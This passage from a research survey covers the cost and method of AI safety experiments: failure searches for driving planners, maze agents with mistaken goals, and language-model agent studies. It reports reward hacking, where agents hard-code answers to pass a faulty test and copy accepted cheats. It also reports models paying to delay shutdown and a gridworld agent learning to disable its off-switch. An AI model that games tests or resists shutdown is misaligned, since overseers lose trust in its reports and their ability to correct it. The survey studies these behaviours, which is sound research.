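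The simulator also seems to have understated the original policy's failure rate. If the true rate were 4.4%, five or more failures in 20 trials would happen only about once in 700 experiments.

### Attacking a copy of the policy

RADIUM's camera tasks relied on a simple renderer that Dawson and colleagues wrote themselves. Differentiating through a renderer that produces realistic video takes too much computing. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues avoided this step for SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two planners that choose a self-driving car's path from camera images. They built a differentiable surrogate, or stand-in, for each planner by copying its decision-making layers and training a small network to feed those layers the positions of cars and lanes instead of video.

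The search controls one other car. It follows the gradient through the surrogate and a simple model of the car's motion, changing the car's acceleration and steering to bring both vehicles to the same place at the same time. A single search tends to rediscover the same failure, so the team sorted attacks into a five-by-five grid by the timing of contact and the angle of approach, and kept the closest attack in each cell. They ran up to 60 searches per starting scene, each with 40 gradient steps.

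Finding 50 scenes took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, or about $40 at $1.35 per GPU-hour. The team estimates that a gradient-free search with the real planner would have taken 4,300 GPU-hours, or about $5,800, because rendering each candidate takes 1.4 GPU-hours. Most of this saving probably comes from leaving out the renderer. A gradient-free search could also avoid rendering by using the same surrogate, but the paper does not include that comparison.

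The surrogate is also imperfect. On ordinary driving data, it predicted 57% of SparseDrive's collisions and 54% of DiffusionDrive's. When the team rendered the 50 attacks found for each planner and ran the real planner on them, SparseDrive hit the attacking car in 32 and DiffusionDrive in 26. Anyone who audits a surrogate has to rerun the suspected failures on the real policy and should expect to miss many others.

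Failures found for one planner were less useful for training the other. Training DiffusionDrive on its own 50 scenes lowered its collision rate in a separate simulator by 18.3 percentage points, from 37.5% to 19.2%. Training it on SparseDrive's scenes lowered the rate by only 6.7 points. A new version of a policy may therefore need a new audit, even if the task hasn't changed.

### Failures that no policy could avoid

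A search for collisions can succeed by creating situations in which no driver could avoid a crash. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the central challenge as finding scenarios that expose failures but remain physically plausible. The scenario must also give the policy a way to avoid the collision.

Seyam and colleagues tested whether the attacks were avoidable by holding the attacking car's path fixed and searching for an escape. They gave the planner's car one second to react and required it to stay four metres clear of the attacker. The test ruled out 15% of the attacks. In a maze, the equivalent test is whether the cheese is reachable.

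A search for failures can go wrong when a single objective rewards both an attack and the other car's escape from it. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that cuts dangerously in front of another. The term that rewards the other car for staying safe can push the attacker away and cancel the attack. The attacker may also chase the other car's evasive move, although that move should come after the cut-in.

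Zeng and colleagues first solve for the attack against a car that has not yet reacted, then hold the attack fixed while solving for that car's response. They write each scenario as a set of rules and measure how far the cars are from breaking or satisfying each one, which gives the search a gradient. A final check accepts only scenarios that satisfy every rule. Their method's share of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher than that of a single weighted objective tuned for each scenario type. Planners failed more often on the edited scenes than on the originals.

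This method differentiates only through the vehicles' motion, so it also works with a closed-source planner. Solving many scenes in one batch on an accelerator produced about nine times as many solved scenes per hour as solving them one at a time.

### Outcomes without a useful derivative

Many of the conditions a researcher would like to vary have no useful derivative. Waymax, a driving simulator written in JAX, can calculate derivatives for most of its inputs, but Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation*, found that many of these derivatives are meaningless. The derivatives of the cars' future positions with respect to the road layout and the traffic lights are all zero, because the equations of motion use neither. The lights could still affect a car through its policy's observations, but they switch between discrete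 states, so they can't be varied by the small amounts a derivative requires. Waymax also treats collisions and driving off the road as yes-or-no outcomes, which block the gradient.

The usual remedy is to replace the yes-or-no outcome with a number that changes gradually, such as the smallest gap between two cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (Nachkov, Zaech and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to predict collisions and off-road driving, and used its gradient to steer a car away from them. An auditor could use the same gradient to steer toward these failures, but would also have to check the network's predictions for errors.

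*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) handles more complicated rules, such as "visit A, then B, and never enter C", by replacing each true-or-false condition with a probability. The paper proves a limit on how far the resulting score can be from the exact one, and the user can tighten that limit. The paper uses the method for training, but an audit could use the same scores.

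Softening does not help when the system's behaviour is discontinuous. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses a generative model to propose conditions and a learned surrogate's gradient to steer them towards failure. The method was competitive with the best existing methods on a standard set of engineering tests. In a test with a car's gear signals, however, the gradient carried no information and the method reverted to unguided sampling.

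### Audits without gradients

To audit their maze agents in Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent for each combination of training method and share of distinguishing levels. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting cell fixed, put the cheese in every one of the 122 remaining open cells in turn, and coloured a map by the agent's average return.

The maps show blind spots, which are cheese positions where an agent does badly even though its training method is fairly robust overall. An average over random mazes would hide them. Some dark cells may be places the mouse cannot reach, and the team's shortest-path program could identify those cells.

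The audit took 512 steps per position, or about 62,000 steps per agent, which takes less than a second even at the training runs' speed of 83,000 steps per second. Trying every starting cell as well would require about 15,000 mazes and take a minute and a half. Trying every arrangement of walls is impossible, because a 13-by-13 grid has about 10⁵⁰ of them. The map covers every cheese position in one maze, but it doesn't establish how the agents behave in other mazes. A gradient would have been useless because the cheese moves in whole cells.

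Robotics researchers also use several gradient-free methods when they cannot try everything:

- *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its tests near the boundary between success and failure, to map the whole boundary instead of finding only the worst case.
- *RoboLab* (2026) runs a policy under varied conditions and then estimates which ones go with success or failure. It handles both continuous quantities, such as the camera's position, and separate categories.
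- *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes small changes to the shapes of objects until a robot can no longer handle them.
- *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) covers twelve environmental factors and includes more than 500 trials on real robots.

In driving, *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose dangerous starting positions because its measure of danger has no derivative. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses gradients to guide a generative model that drives the attacking car, but treats the planner under test as a black box.

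### Choosing between enumeration, sampling and gradients

Enumeration works well when there are few parameters and each has a short list of values. At ten values each, three parameters give 1,000 combinations and six give a million.

Random sampling works with any number of parameters. As with training runs, it takes about 3/q rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in a share *q* of conditions. Whether that is affordable depends mainly on the price of a rollout:

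| Share of conditions that cause a failure | Rollouts needed | Maze | Five drones | Rendered driving clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | under 1 second | 10 seconds | 420 GPU-hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5 seconds | 100 seconds | 4,200 GPU-hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 77 minutes | 27 hours | 4.2 million GPU-hours |

The maze times are based on 128-step rollouts at training speed, and the driving times include only rendering. At $1.35 an hour, looking for a one-in-a-million failure in the maze costs less than $2. A fast simulator can therefore make plain sampling cheap enough to remove much of the need for gradients. Gradients are worth using only if they reduce the number of rollouts by a larger factor than they lengthen each one.

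| Situation | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| A few parameters, with few values each | Enumerate them |
| A budget of at least 3/q rollouts, where q is the smallest failure rate that matters | Sample at random |
| Failures too rare to sample, dozens of continuous parameters or more, and a smooth outcome with checked gradients | Follow gradients from many random starting points |
| Failures too rare to sample, and a jumpy outcome or a closed simulator | Use adaptive sampling or reinforcement learning |

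The methods also combine well. A researcher could enumerate ten road layouts, draw 1,000 random traffic patterns in each, and start a gradient search from the most dangerous patterns. The random samples would also provide an estimate of how often the policy fails, which the gradient search can't provide.

### What an audit can establish

If a failure reappears when the researcher reruns it in the full simulator, that proves the policy can fail in that simulator, but not that the failure can happen in reality. A second physics engine or a hardware test can help check that. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) searches for counterexamples on a learned model, then tests each one on the real system. In one case, the model predicted a safety score of −2.13 and the real system scored −2.01. A score below zero is a violation.

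The number of failures a search finds does not measure how often a policy fails. DiffusionDrive hit the attacking car in 26 of 50 scenes, but the search had chosen those scenes to cause collisions, so the result does not mean that the planner crashes in half of its encounters with other cars.

A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence, and how weak depends on the method. If 300 random samples contain no failure, that limits the failure rate to about 1%, as with training runs. Gradient searches give no such limit, because all 300 may have stopped at the same harmless local peak, or the gradient may have been zero where it was needed to lead them to a failure. No search can find a failure that the simulator leaves out, and Dawson and colleagues mention loose cables and lost network packets as examples.

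A researcher can measure how well a search finds failures by planting some. They could train 20 policies, each with a known weakness such as reacting late to wind from one direction, and count how many of the weaknesses the search detects. If it detects 19, a search that finds nothing in a new policy is fairly reassuring about weaknesses of that kind, but if it detects only eight, finding nothing means little.

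The cheese maps show only the first of eight seeds for each condition, and another agent trained the same way could have different blind spots. Auditing many agents is practical when each audit takes a second.

### Searching for a wrong goal

Bad outcomes alone do not show which goal an agent is pursuing. A drone that loses radio contact in a strong wind, for example, is probably flying poorly rather than pursuing the wrong goal. The maze team therefore also scored its agents on the wrong goal it suspected them of pursuing.

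None of the gradient-based searches described here looks for a wrong goal. They look for collisions, broken rules, lost connections and other bad outcomes.

In principle, a researcher could search for conditions that maximize this difference:

return under the suspected wrong goal − return under the intended goal

Suppose a walking robot was trained to reach a charging station that always stood by the north wall. The search could vary the station's position and the floor's height at 100 points, looking for rooms where the robot walks steadily to the north wall instead of to the station. It would need smoothly changing returns for reaching the wall and for reaching the station, such as returns based on the robot's final distance from each.

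Such a search could easily mislead the researcher. It might put the station on top of a cliff, where any robot would score badly on the intended goal, so the researcher would need to check that the station in each room is reachable. The researcher should also run the same search against a robot trained with stations in many places. If the search finds rooms with a reachable station where the difference is large for the first robot but not for the second, a wrong goal becomes a more likely explanation than a difficult floor.

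The method would still find only the wrong goal that the researcher wrote into the formula. If only the station's two coordinates varied, a map like the one for the cheese would be simpler and more complete than a gradient search. Gradients might help once the floor's 100 heights varied too, provided the gradients remained reliable when the robot's feet hit the ground.

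## Experiments on language-model agents

The maze experiments were cheap because both the maze and the agent were small. A language-model agent writes a command, reads the result and writes another command, and each round takes seconds on a large GPU. The training runs in *The Cost of Failure* (2026) are typical. Each took about 45 hours on four A800s in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The A800 is a variant of the A100, so at the A100 price used earlier, one run costs about $240. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) reports using a similar amount of computing, about 20 hours on eight newer GPUs.

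At $240 a run, the sample sizes from the section on seeds become hard to afford:

| Failure rates to tell apart | Runs in both conditions | Cost with maze agents | Cost with language models in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 40 | $36 | $9,700 |
| 10% and 20% | 398 | $358 | $97,000 |

### Where the time goes

Training alternates between rollouts, in which the model acts, and updates to its weights. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed this loop in *ROSE* for models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Rollouts took over 70% of the time, even though the tasks were only ALFWorld and FrozenLake, a game played on a small grid. Simulating a move in FrozenLake takes almost no time, so the model's reading and writing probably account for nearly all of that game's rollout time.

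Adding GPUs has a limited effect on rollout time, because a model writes its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. Rollouts took 82% of the time even with four times as many GPUs as the weight updates. The team estimates that with unlimited GPUs, a round of rollouts would still take 216 seconds, compared with 164 for the update. In a measurement on a larger model, writing took 74% of the time but produced only 3% of the tokens processed. The model read the rest, which it can do in parallel.

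The environment's share of the running time varies a lot between tasks. In *ObsSpec*, Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that agents working in a Linux terminal spent 47.1% of their time waiting for commands to finish. In *AutoForge* (2025), which trains agents on synthetic tools, the model took six times as long as the environment. When researchers only test agents, there are no weight updates, and the environment can take most of the time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that tools took 54% to 73% of the time, depending on the model.

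By Amdahl's law, these shares limit what a faster environment can do:

| Experiment | Environment's share of the time | Speed-up if the environment took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Training on synthetic tools | 14% | 1.17 times |
| Acting in a terminal | 47% | 1.9 times |
| Testing agents that run code | 54% to 73% | 2.2 to 3.7 times |

For the terminal agents, even the limit of 1.9 is too high for a whole training run, because it leaves out weight updates. If rollouts take roughly 70% of the run, based on Gao and colleagues' measurements, then waiting takes about 33% of it and the limit falls to 1.5, far below the gains from porting small-agent environments.

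The limit also applies to time, and the saving in money may be smaller because the GPU can write text for one agent while another waits for a command. During tests, much of the tool time is spent running code that the agent wrote, which a faster simulator cannot replace if the experiment depends on what the code does.

The environment can take up a small share of training time even when agents are much smaller than these. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, the rewritten single-player games took at most 4% of training time once the policy had 200 million parameters, a fortieth the size of an 8-billion-parameter model.

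### What can replace a fast simulator

#### Text games

A few text games run entirely on a GPU. Farr's BOONTA library, for example, compiles Wordle into the training program. The rules of such games are simple and exact, so a port can match the original perfectly, but the FrozenLake timings suggest that the port would save almost no time when a language model is playing. Researchers may need new games more than faster ones. Google's *GRL* (2025), which describes a project that turns video games into training tasks for language models, identifies the shortage of environments with checkable rewards as a primary bottleneck.

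Converting a richer environment to JAX can remove the text that a language model needs. *NetForge RL* (2026) describes a cyber defence simulator with two versions. On the same laptop, the full version ran at 144 steps per second, and a JAX version running 4,096 copies reached 250,000. But the JAX version omits the part that produces security logs as text, along with the event queue and some effects of commands. Researchers could use it to train a small network that takes numerical input, but not a language model that investigates attacks by reading logs.

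#### Tool responses written by a model

A second language model can also simulate the environment. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) used a model to write the tools' responses, so nobody had to build the tools. This can be inexpensive. The experiments in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026), in which models predicted what ALFWorld would return after each action, took about 7.5 hours on an H100, or $21 at the price used earlier.

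The main difficulty is consistency. If an agent deletes a file at step 3, the simulating model must still treat it as deleted at step 40. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) warns that long rollouts can drift away from anything a real environment could produce, and *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models predict a program's results less accurately as linked changes accumulate. *CompoWorld* (2026) limits the problem by using real code wherever possible. A model simulates only 7.1% of its tools, and about 10% of the training samples use one of these simulated tools.

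CompoWorld evaluates its environments mainly by whether training in them improves agents elsewhere. That test is reasonable for a company that wants a better agent, but not enough for a safety experiment. Suppose an agent tampers with a test file, and the simulating model wrongly reports that the tests still fail. The agent then learns that cheating doesn't work, and the researcher underestimates how often it would cheat with real tools. Realistic appearance is not enough either. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a score based on whether a language model can tell real environments from synthetic ones, but a plausible, incorrect test report could still score well.

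#### Learned world models

A learned world model is a network trained on records of a real environment to predict what will happen next. Montgomery and colleagues trained a small one, with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict the output of terminal commands. Its prediction matched the real output exactly in 66.4% of attempts. Each prediction took 0.10 seconds on average, compared with 1.69 seconds to run the command.

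The agent uses the prediction only to start writing its next command while the current one is still running, and it discards that work if the prediction is wrong. No false output enters the training data, but the saving is small. Time spent acting fell by 9.3% for an 8-billion-parameter agent and 14.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. A correct prediction can save at most the time the agent needs to write its next command, and wrong predictions waste GPU time that other agents could have used.

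The world model also had eight GPUs of its own, as many as the smaller agent. With these included, the GPU-hours spent on acting rose by about 80%, while the time taken fell by 9.3%. A model that small may not need eight GPUs, so using fewer could reduce the extra GPU-hours.

Replacing the terminal completely would save more time, but the world model's errors would then affect the experiment. If each prediction has a 66.4% chance of being exactly right, independently of the others, only about 2% of ten-command episodes would contain no error. Many errors, such as a wrong date, would be harmless. But accuracy also falls as the agent learns to do new things. A world model that stopped learning after step 100 of the agent's training was 4.8 percentage points less accurate by step 200 than one that kept learning. An agent that discovers a new way to cheat is likely to be in a situation that was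 rare in the world model's training data.

Someone also has to run the real environment first to collect the records. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) used 5,200 ALFWorld episodes to train its model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used more than ten million records from terminals, phones, websites and four other kinds of environment. Its developers say their aim is control rather than lower costs. For example, a user can make the simulated computer run out of disk space halfway through an installation. An auditor could use this to create rare situations cheaply, then rebuild the worrying ones with real tools.

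### Gradients when the output is text

Sampling text blocks the derivative through an episode, just as choosing between "right" and "down" did on the grid. A language model picks each token at random according to its probability, and slightly raising the probability of the chosen token doesn't change the text. A researcher could feed a network a weighted blend of two words, but a terminal can't run a blend of two commands. A learned world model doesn't solve this, because its output is also sampled text.

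Zeroth-order methods still work, because they only need to know how each weight affects the probability of the text the model wrote:

gradient estimate = average of (reward − baseline) × gradient of log(probability of the agent's text)

*VinePPO* (2024) explains two common methods that get the baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, RLOO gives the success a weight of 1 and each failure −1/3, while GRPO gives them 1.73 and −0.58. GRPO's estimate is slightly biased because each attempt's own reward is part of its baseline.

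If all four attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Some training programs keep sampling until they have enough groups with mixed results. In one such run, Gao and colleagues saw the number of episodes in a step reach 5.7 times the planned batch. A budget based on the planned batch would be far too low, especially for a rare behaviour that most groups never show.

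### Twenty thousand agents without a fast simulator

Researchers who study existing models can skip training and collect large samples with ordinary tools. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. Each agent had a folder of files, five simple tools and a programming problem. One of the problem's tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions told agents not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that recognized the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

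Some agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each submission.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted code | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
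| On a new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% |
| On a new problem, after seeing an empty record on an earlier one | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In such a network, without one | 2% |

The large sample let Vaid trace the causes by changing one thing at a time. The 33% came mostly from a sentence telling teams that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams without it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the cheat had no label, with 20% of agents still cheating, but 82% cheated despite the warning when the record showed the cheat as accepted.

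These numbers measure the behaviour of a few finished models. Repeating a condition gives a new sample of text from the same weights, much like testing one maze agent in more mazes. At least four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Its training may explain why it differed from gpt-5.6-luna, but the two models differ in too many ways for this experiment to show which part of the training matters. Testing the effect of any one part would require training several models with and without it.

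The agents are not fully independent either. Most conditions used 14 problems with six agents on each, and the 9,167 agents in the network experiment belonged to only 12 networks. Results in the network experiment depended heavily on the problem. Cheating spread from 11% of agents to 30% in three rounds on one problem, while none of the 3,055 agents on the other cheated. We would probably have learned more about networks from a few more problems than from thousands more agents.

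### Language-model studies that repeat the training

Some safety researchers do train language models several times. Cullen and colleagues, whose gridworld agents learned not to favour longer or shorter episodes, gave the same kind of training to two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five seeds each. They avoided most of the costs described above by replacing the gridworld with multiple-choice questions. In one question, the model has to write a policy memo, and it chooses whether to keep its normal shutdown time or ask for more, and whether to do better or worse work. Each episode is a single answer, so training doesn't have to wait for tools to run.

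*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model in a small environment with a hidden state, using six seeds.

With five seeds and no bad runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 52%, by the interval used earlier. The seeds also introduce less variation than they do for a maze agent, which starts from random weights. All five copies of Qwen start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the final stage of training. Another pretraining run might have produced a model that responds differently. Cullen and colleagues partly checked for this by using two model families.

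### Do findings from small agents carry over?

The shutdown research is the clearest case of a gridworld result that researchers later tested in language models. Thornley and colleagues first showed the result with very simple agents in a single gridworld, and Cullen and colleagues then extended it.

The main result carried over. On new tasks, the trained language models chose shorter and longer episodes almost equally often and nearly always chose the better work. The team also tested them on a harder kind of question that the training had not included, in which a model could do slightly worse work in exchange for a better chance of a late shutdown.

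| Model | Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | Questions on which paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, after | 30% | 0.6% |
| Llama, before | 42% | 53% |
| Llama, after | 23% | 0% |

How well the method works depends on how the model chooses its answers. If it always picks the most likely answer, it almost never gives something up to influence shutdown. If it samples answers according to their probabilities, it still does so in about a quarter of cases, though the method aims for almost none.

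In the gridworlds, agents with the new reward learned to be useful about as quickly as ordinary agents, but in Cullen and colleagues' first language-model experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they took much longer to reach the maximum score. Language models also pose a difficulty that the gridworld agents did not. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) shows that they are bad at choosing at random when asked to, and strongly favour "C" when they write multiple-choice questions. Cullen and colleagues' results show that training can produce an even split between labelled answers. The results don't establish whether a model can keep its choices random over a long task with real tools, but Cullen and colleagues plan to test their method in such environments.

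The hidden-state study first found its effects in small agents, then described the same environment to a language model in words. The structure of the hidden state again limited how much the model could learn, but another effect, in which agents earned the reward despite a gap in what they perceived, did not reappear. The study presents this as a check on transfer, not as a result about larger models.

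Two cases are too few to settle how far findings from small agents apply to large ones, and researchers may be more likely to test a finding on language models if it already looks promising. The argument for small agents is that they allow experiments that would otherwise be too expensive. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained about 880 maze agents from scratch and knew exactly what each had seen in training. With language models, at $240 a run, the same set of experiments would cost over $200,000, and every run would still share the same pretraining.

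The argument against using simple simulated agents is that some dangerous behaviour requires abilities they lack. Vaid's language-model agents cheated more after reading that a system had accepted someone else's cheat. A maze agent can't read a label, understand a rule against cheating or write code to get around a test, so training a thousand of them would not reveal this kind of cheating, however fast the simulator runs.

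Which argument is stronger depends on what causes the failure. If an agent learns the wrong goal because the right one makes a difference in only 1% of its training, a maze is a sensible place to start. Language models can also have training data in which two goals nearly always agree, though the exact threshold will probably be different for them. If the failure depends on understanding instructions or noticing how a grader works, the researcher needs a language model from the beginning.

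For failures of the first kind, a researcher can use both maze agents and language models. The researcher could use a few hundred maze agents to find the training conditions that matter most, then train language models under two of them. With 20 runs per condition, this second stage would cost about $9,700 and reveal only large effects, so finding no difference would not show that the maze result was wrong.

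## Checking whether the choice of simulator has biased the research

A researcher whose budget covers either a thousand runs in a maze or ten in a richer world will often choose the maze. If many researchers do this, the field's conclusions may describe mazes better than they describe AI systems in general. Hooker (2020) calls this kind of problem *The Hardware Lottery*, which an idea wins if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker gives examples from early computer science in which good ideas looked like failures, and expects specialized chips to make unusual ideas more expensive to pursue.

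*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes how hardware built for transformers, the networks behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion models even if those would be better in the long run. It also points out that concentrating on what the hardware does well can speed up progress.

Reinforcement learning as a whole gained much less from GPUs than image recognition and language processing did, so it "lost the hardware lottery", a phrase that Ponse and colleagues repeat. GPU-native simulators help, but only for the environments and algorithms that fit them.

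Convenient tools do not always lead to wrong conclusions. The size of the error depends on two things:

bias = share of relevant environments left out × (average result in those included − average result in those left out)

Suppose half of the relevant environments are too slow to use, and a remedy works in 90% of the fast ones but 50% of the slow ones. Researchers would report 90% when the true figure is 70%. If the remedy worked equally often in both, leaving out the slow ones would not change the estimate. Showing bias therefore requires evidence both that researchers avoid some environments and that results differ in those environments.

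Simulators could cause such a bias by favouring environments that compile, physics that is smooth, or algorithms that suit the hardware.

### Environments that compile

The adversarial training methods in the maze experiment belong to a field called unsupervised environment design. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) notes that the field's current libraries use JAX and so work mainly with the "relatively small" set of JAX environments. That set has grown to the 333 environments in Jaxnasium, but Ponse and colleagues write that the vast majority of environments still can't be fully compiled.

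Rutherford and colleagues also found that results can change in a new environment. Researchers often test these methods in grid mazes, but the team built JaxNav, in which robots move continuously and detect obstacles only with simulated lidar, a laser range finder. When several robots shared the space, the leading adversarial methods did no better than domain randomization, which trains on random levels.

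To find out why, the team checked how these methods scored 2,500 levels for a single robot. One common estimate of regret did not correlate with how much the robot could still learn from a level, and correlated slightly with how often it already succeeded. The robot therefore spent much of its training on levels it had mastered. The team suspects the estimate is noisy because a robot that sees little of its surroundings predicts its future reward poorly.

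The maze experiment could not have revealed this problem because its agents see the whole maze. Its sampled estimate also uses measured returns instead of the agent's predictions, which may make it less noisy. JaxNav tests navigation, not wrong goals, so it doesn't contradict the maze results, but it gives a reason to doubt that they would hold for agents with a limited view. JaxNav is itself a JAX environment, so in this case researchers could find the problem without returning to a slow simulator.

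Compiled code needs fixed array sizes, which also limits what researchers can simulate. *JaxMARL* lists environments with a varying number of agents as a difficulty. The programmer sets a maximum number at the start, and agents that have left the game keep submitting dummy actions. If an experiment reserves places for 100 agents but has ten on average, about 90% of the computation for agents is wasted. A researcher studying agents that copy themselves might drop the question or allow only a few copies.

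Porting an environment to a new simulator can change what an experiment measures. STORM, a set of social dilemmas in *JaxMARL*, is inspired by the older Melting Pot suite. Agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix they hold determines how likely they are to cooperate when they meet. In Melting Pot each agent starts with one coin of each kind, but in STORM it starts with none. An agent that picks up three defect coins in STORM therefore never cooperates. If it had started with one coin of each kind, it would hold one cooperate coin out of five and cooperate 20% of the time, so the same behaviour would produce a different rate of cooperation. STORM also uses an 8-by-8 grid without walls, while Melting Pot's grid is typically 23 by 15 and has walls.

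CRAX, the robot safety benchmark, lacks some collision types, which rules out some scenarios. Because CRAX is fast, Tomilin and colleagues made most of its inherited tasks harder, for example with denser hazards and, at higher levels, a moving goal. They warn that scores on these tasks are not comparable with published results from Safety-Gymnasium, so researchers who switch to CRAX for its speed lose that comparison with earlier work.

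### Physics that is smooth

There is less evidence that researchers choose environments because they are smooth. The clearest example is RADIUM, the method that searches for a policy's failures. Dawson and colleagues wrote their own simple renderer for its camera tasks, which gave them gradients through the images.

Gradients helped a lot on the smoother tasks, which had no cameras, but much less clearly on the camera tasks. If the team had tested only the smoother ones, readers would probably have expected too much from gradients elsewhere.

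Softened physics can also hide failures. The humanoid policies described earlier worked in a simulator with a very soft floor, then fell in all 20 runs in MuJoCo. A researcher who tested them only in the soft simulator would have called them reliable. Smooth physics is worst at representing slips, jams and hard collisions, which are among the failures that an auditor of robots most needs to find.

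### Algorithms that suit the hardware

*JaxMARL* reports that PPO clearly beat several forms of Q-learning, which learns to predict the value of each action. Part of this advantage may come from the hardware. Q-learning needs a balance between collecting experience and learning from it, which running many environments in parallel upsets, so the team ran fewer than with PPO. Q-learning also keeps past experience in a buffer, which uses so much GPU memory that the team left the card game Hanabi and the largest combat tasks out of the comparison. Q-learning took six times as long to train as PPO in the combat tasks and ten times as long in Overcooked. The team suggests that a system that runs the environments separately from the learning would suit Q-learning better, but did not build one.

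The main comparison in CRAX includes only algorithms that, like PPO, learn from fresh experience. Tomilin and colleagues chose them partly because they suit a compiled training loop. In a separate experiment on four tasks, the team tested SACLag, a safe algorithm that reuses stored experience. On the task where a humanoid must stay under a low ceiling, SACLag kept within the safety limit and earned a reward of 4,988. The best of the seven safe algorithms in the main comparison earned 4,848. The difference may be due to chance, but SACLag's result shows that the main comparison left out a strong competitor.

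The choice of algorithm can also change a conclusion about safety. In the off-switch gridworld from 2017, A2C learned to press the button that prevents interruption, while Rainbow, which unlike A2C uses a replay buffer, took the direct route. A researcher who tested only PPO and its relatives might have missed one of these behaviours. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained all their maze agents with PPO, so agents trained with a replay buffer might need a different share of distinguishing levels to learn the right goal.

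Fast simulators also make new algorithms practical. Rutherford and colleagues propose one that scores each level by p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is highest, at 0.25, for levels the agent solves half the time. With the default settings, the algorithm tries out 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each, then trains for 50 updates and repeats. The ten million steps spent trying out levels would take about two minutes at the speed of the JAX maze runs, but an hour and a half at the speed of the Procgen runs.

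This algorithm beat the older methods in all four environments the team tested, including Minigrid, but it may be a poor choice for preventing goal misgeneralization. An agent that always goes to the corner almost never reaches cheese placed elsewhere, so in those levels p and the score are both close to 0, while regret is close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that researchers had not yet studied methods of this kind for goal misgeneralization.

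### What changed between Procgen and the JAX mazes

The maze experiment is a good test of whether the choice of simulator has biased the research, because its three tasks are JAX versions of tasks that Langosco and colleagues built in Procgen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list the main differences between the two versions.

| Feature | Procgen | JAX version |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | A colour image | True-or-false grids, at least one for each kind of object |
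| Size of the maze | Varies | Always 13 by 13 |
| Walls | Procgen's maze algorithm | Each cell has a 25% chance of being a wall |
| Cue for the wrong goal in the second maze task | Colour | A dish that appears in six identical grids |

#### Size and walls

The wall layout still varies in the JAX version, but the size is fixed, so the top left corner is always the same cell. That may make "go to the corner" easier to learn than it was in Procgen.

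The simpler walls may have put domain randomization at a slight disadvantage. The walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of mazes when it is in the corner, and in about 7% when it can be anywhere. Domain randomization keeps training on these impossible mazes, while the adversarial methods soon drop them. This disadvantage probably doesn't explain the main result, because in Cheese on a Dish domain randomization still trailed most of the adversarial methods at low shares, even with 7.5 times as much training.

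#### The six dish grids

The change from images to grids had a larger effect. In Procgen, nobody had made colour more prominent than shape, but the network and the images led the agent to follow colour. In the JAX version, the cheese and the dish would each have had one grid, and ordinary levels would have given the agent no reason to prefer either. The team therefore repeated the dish grid to create a preference.

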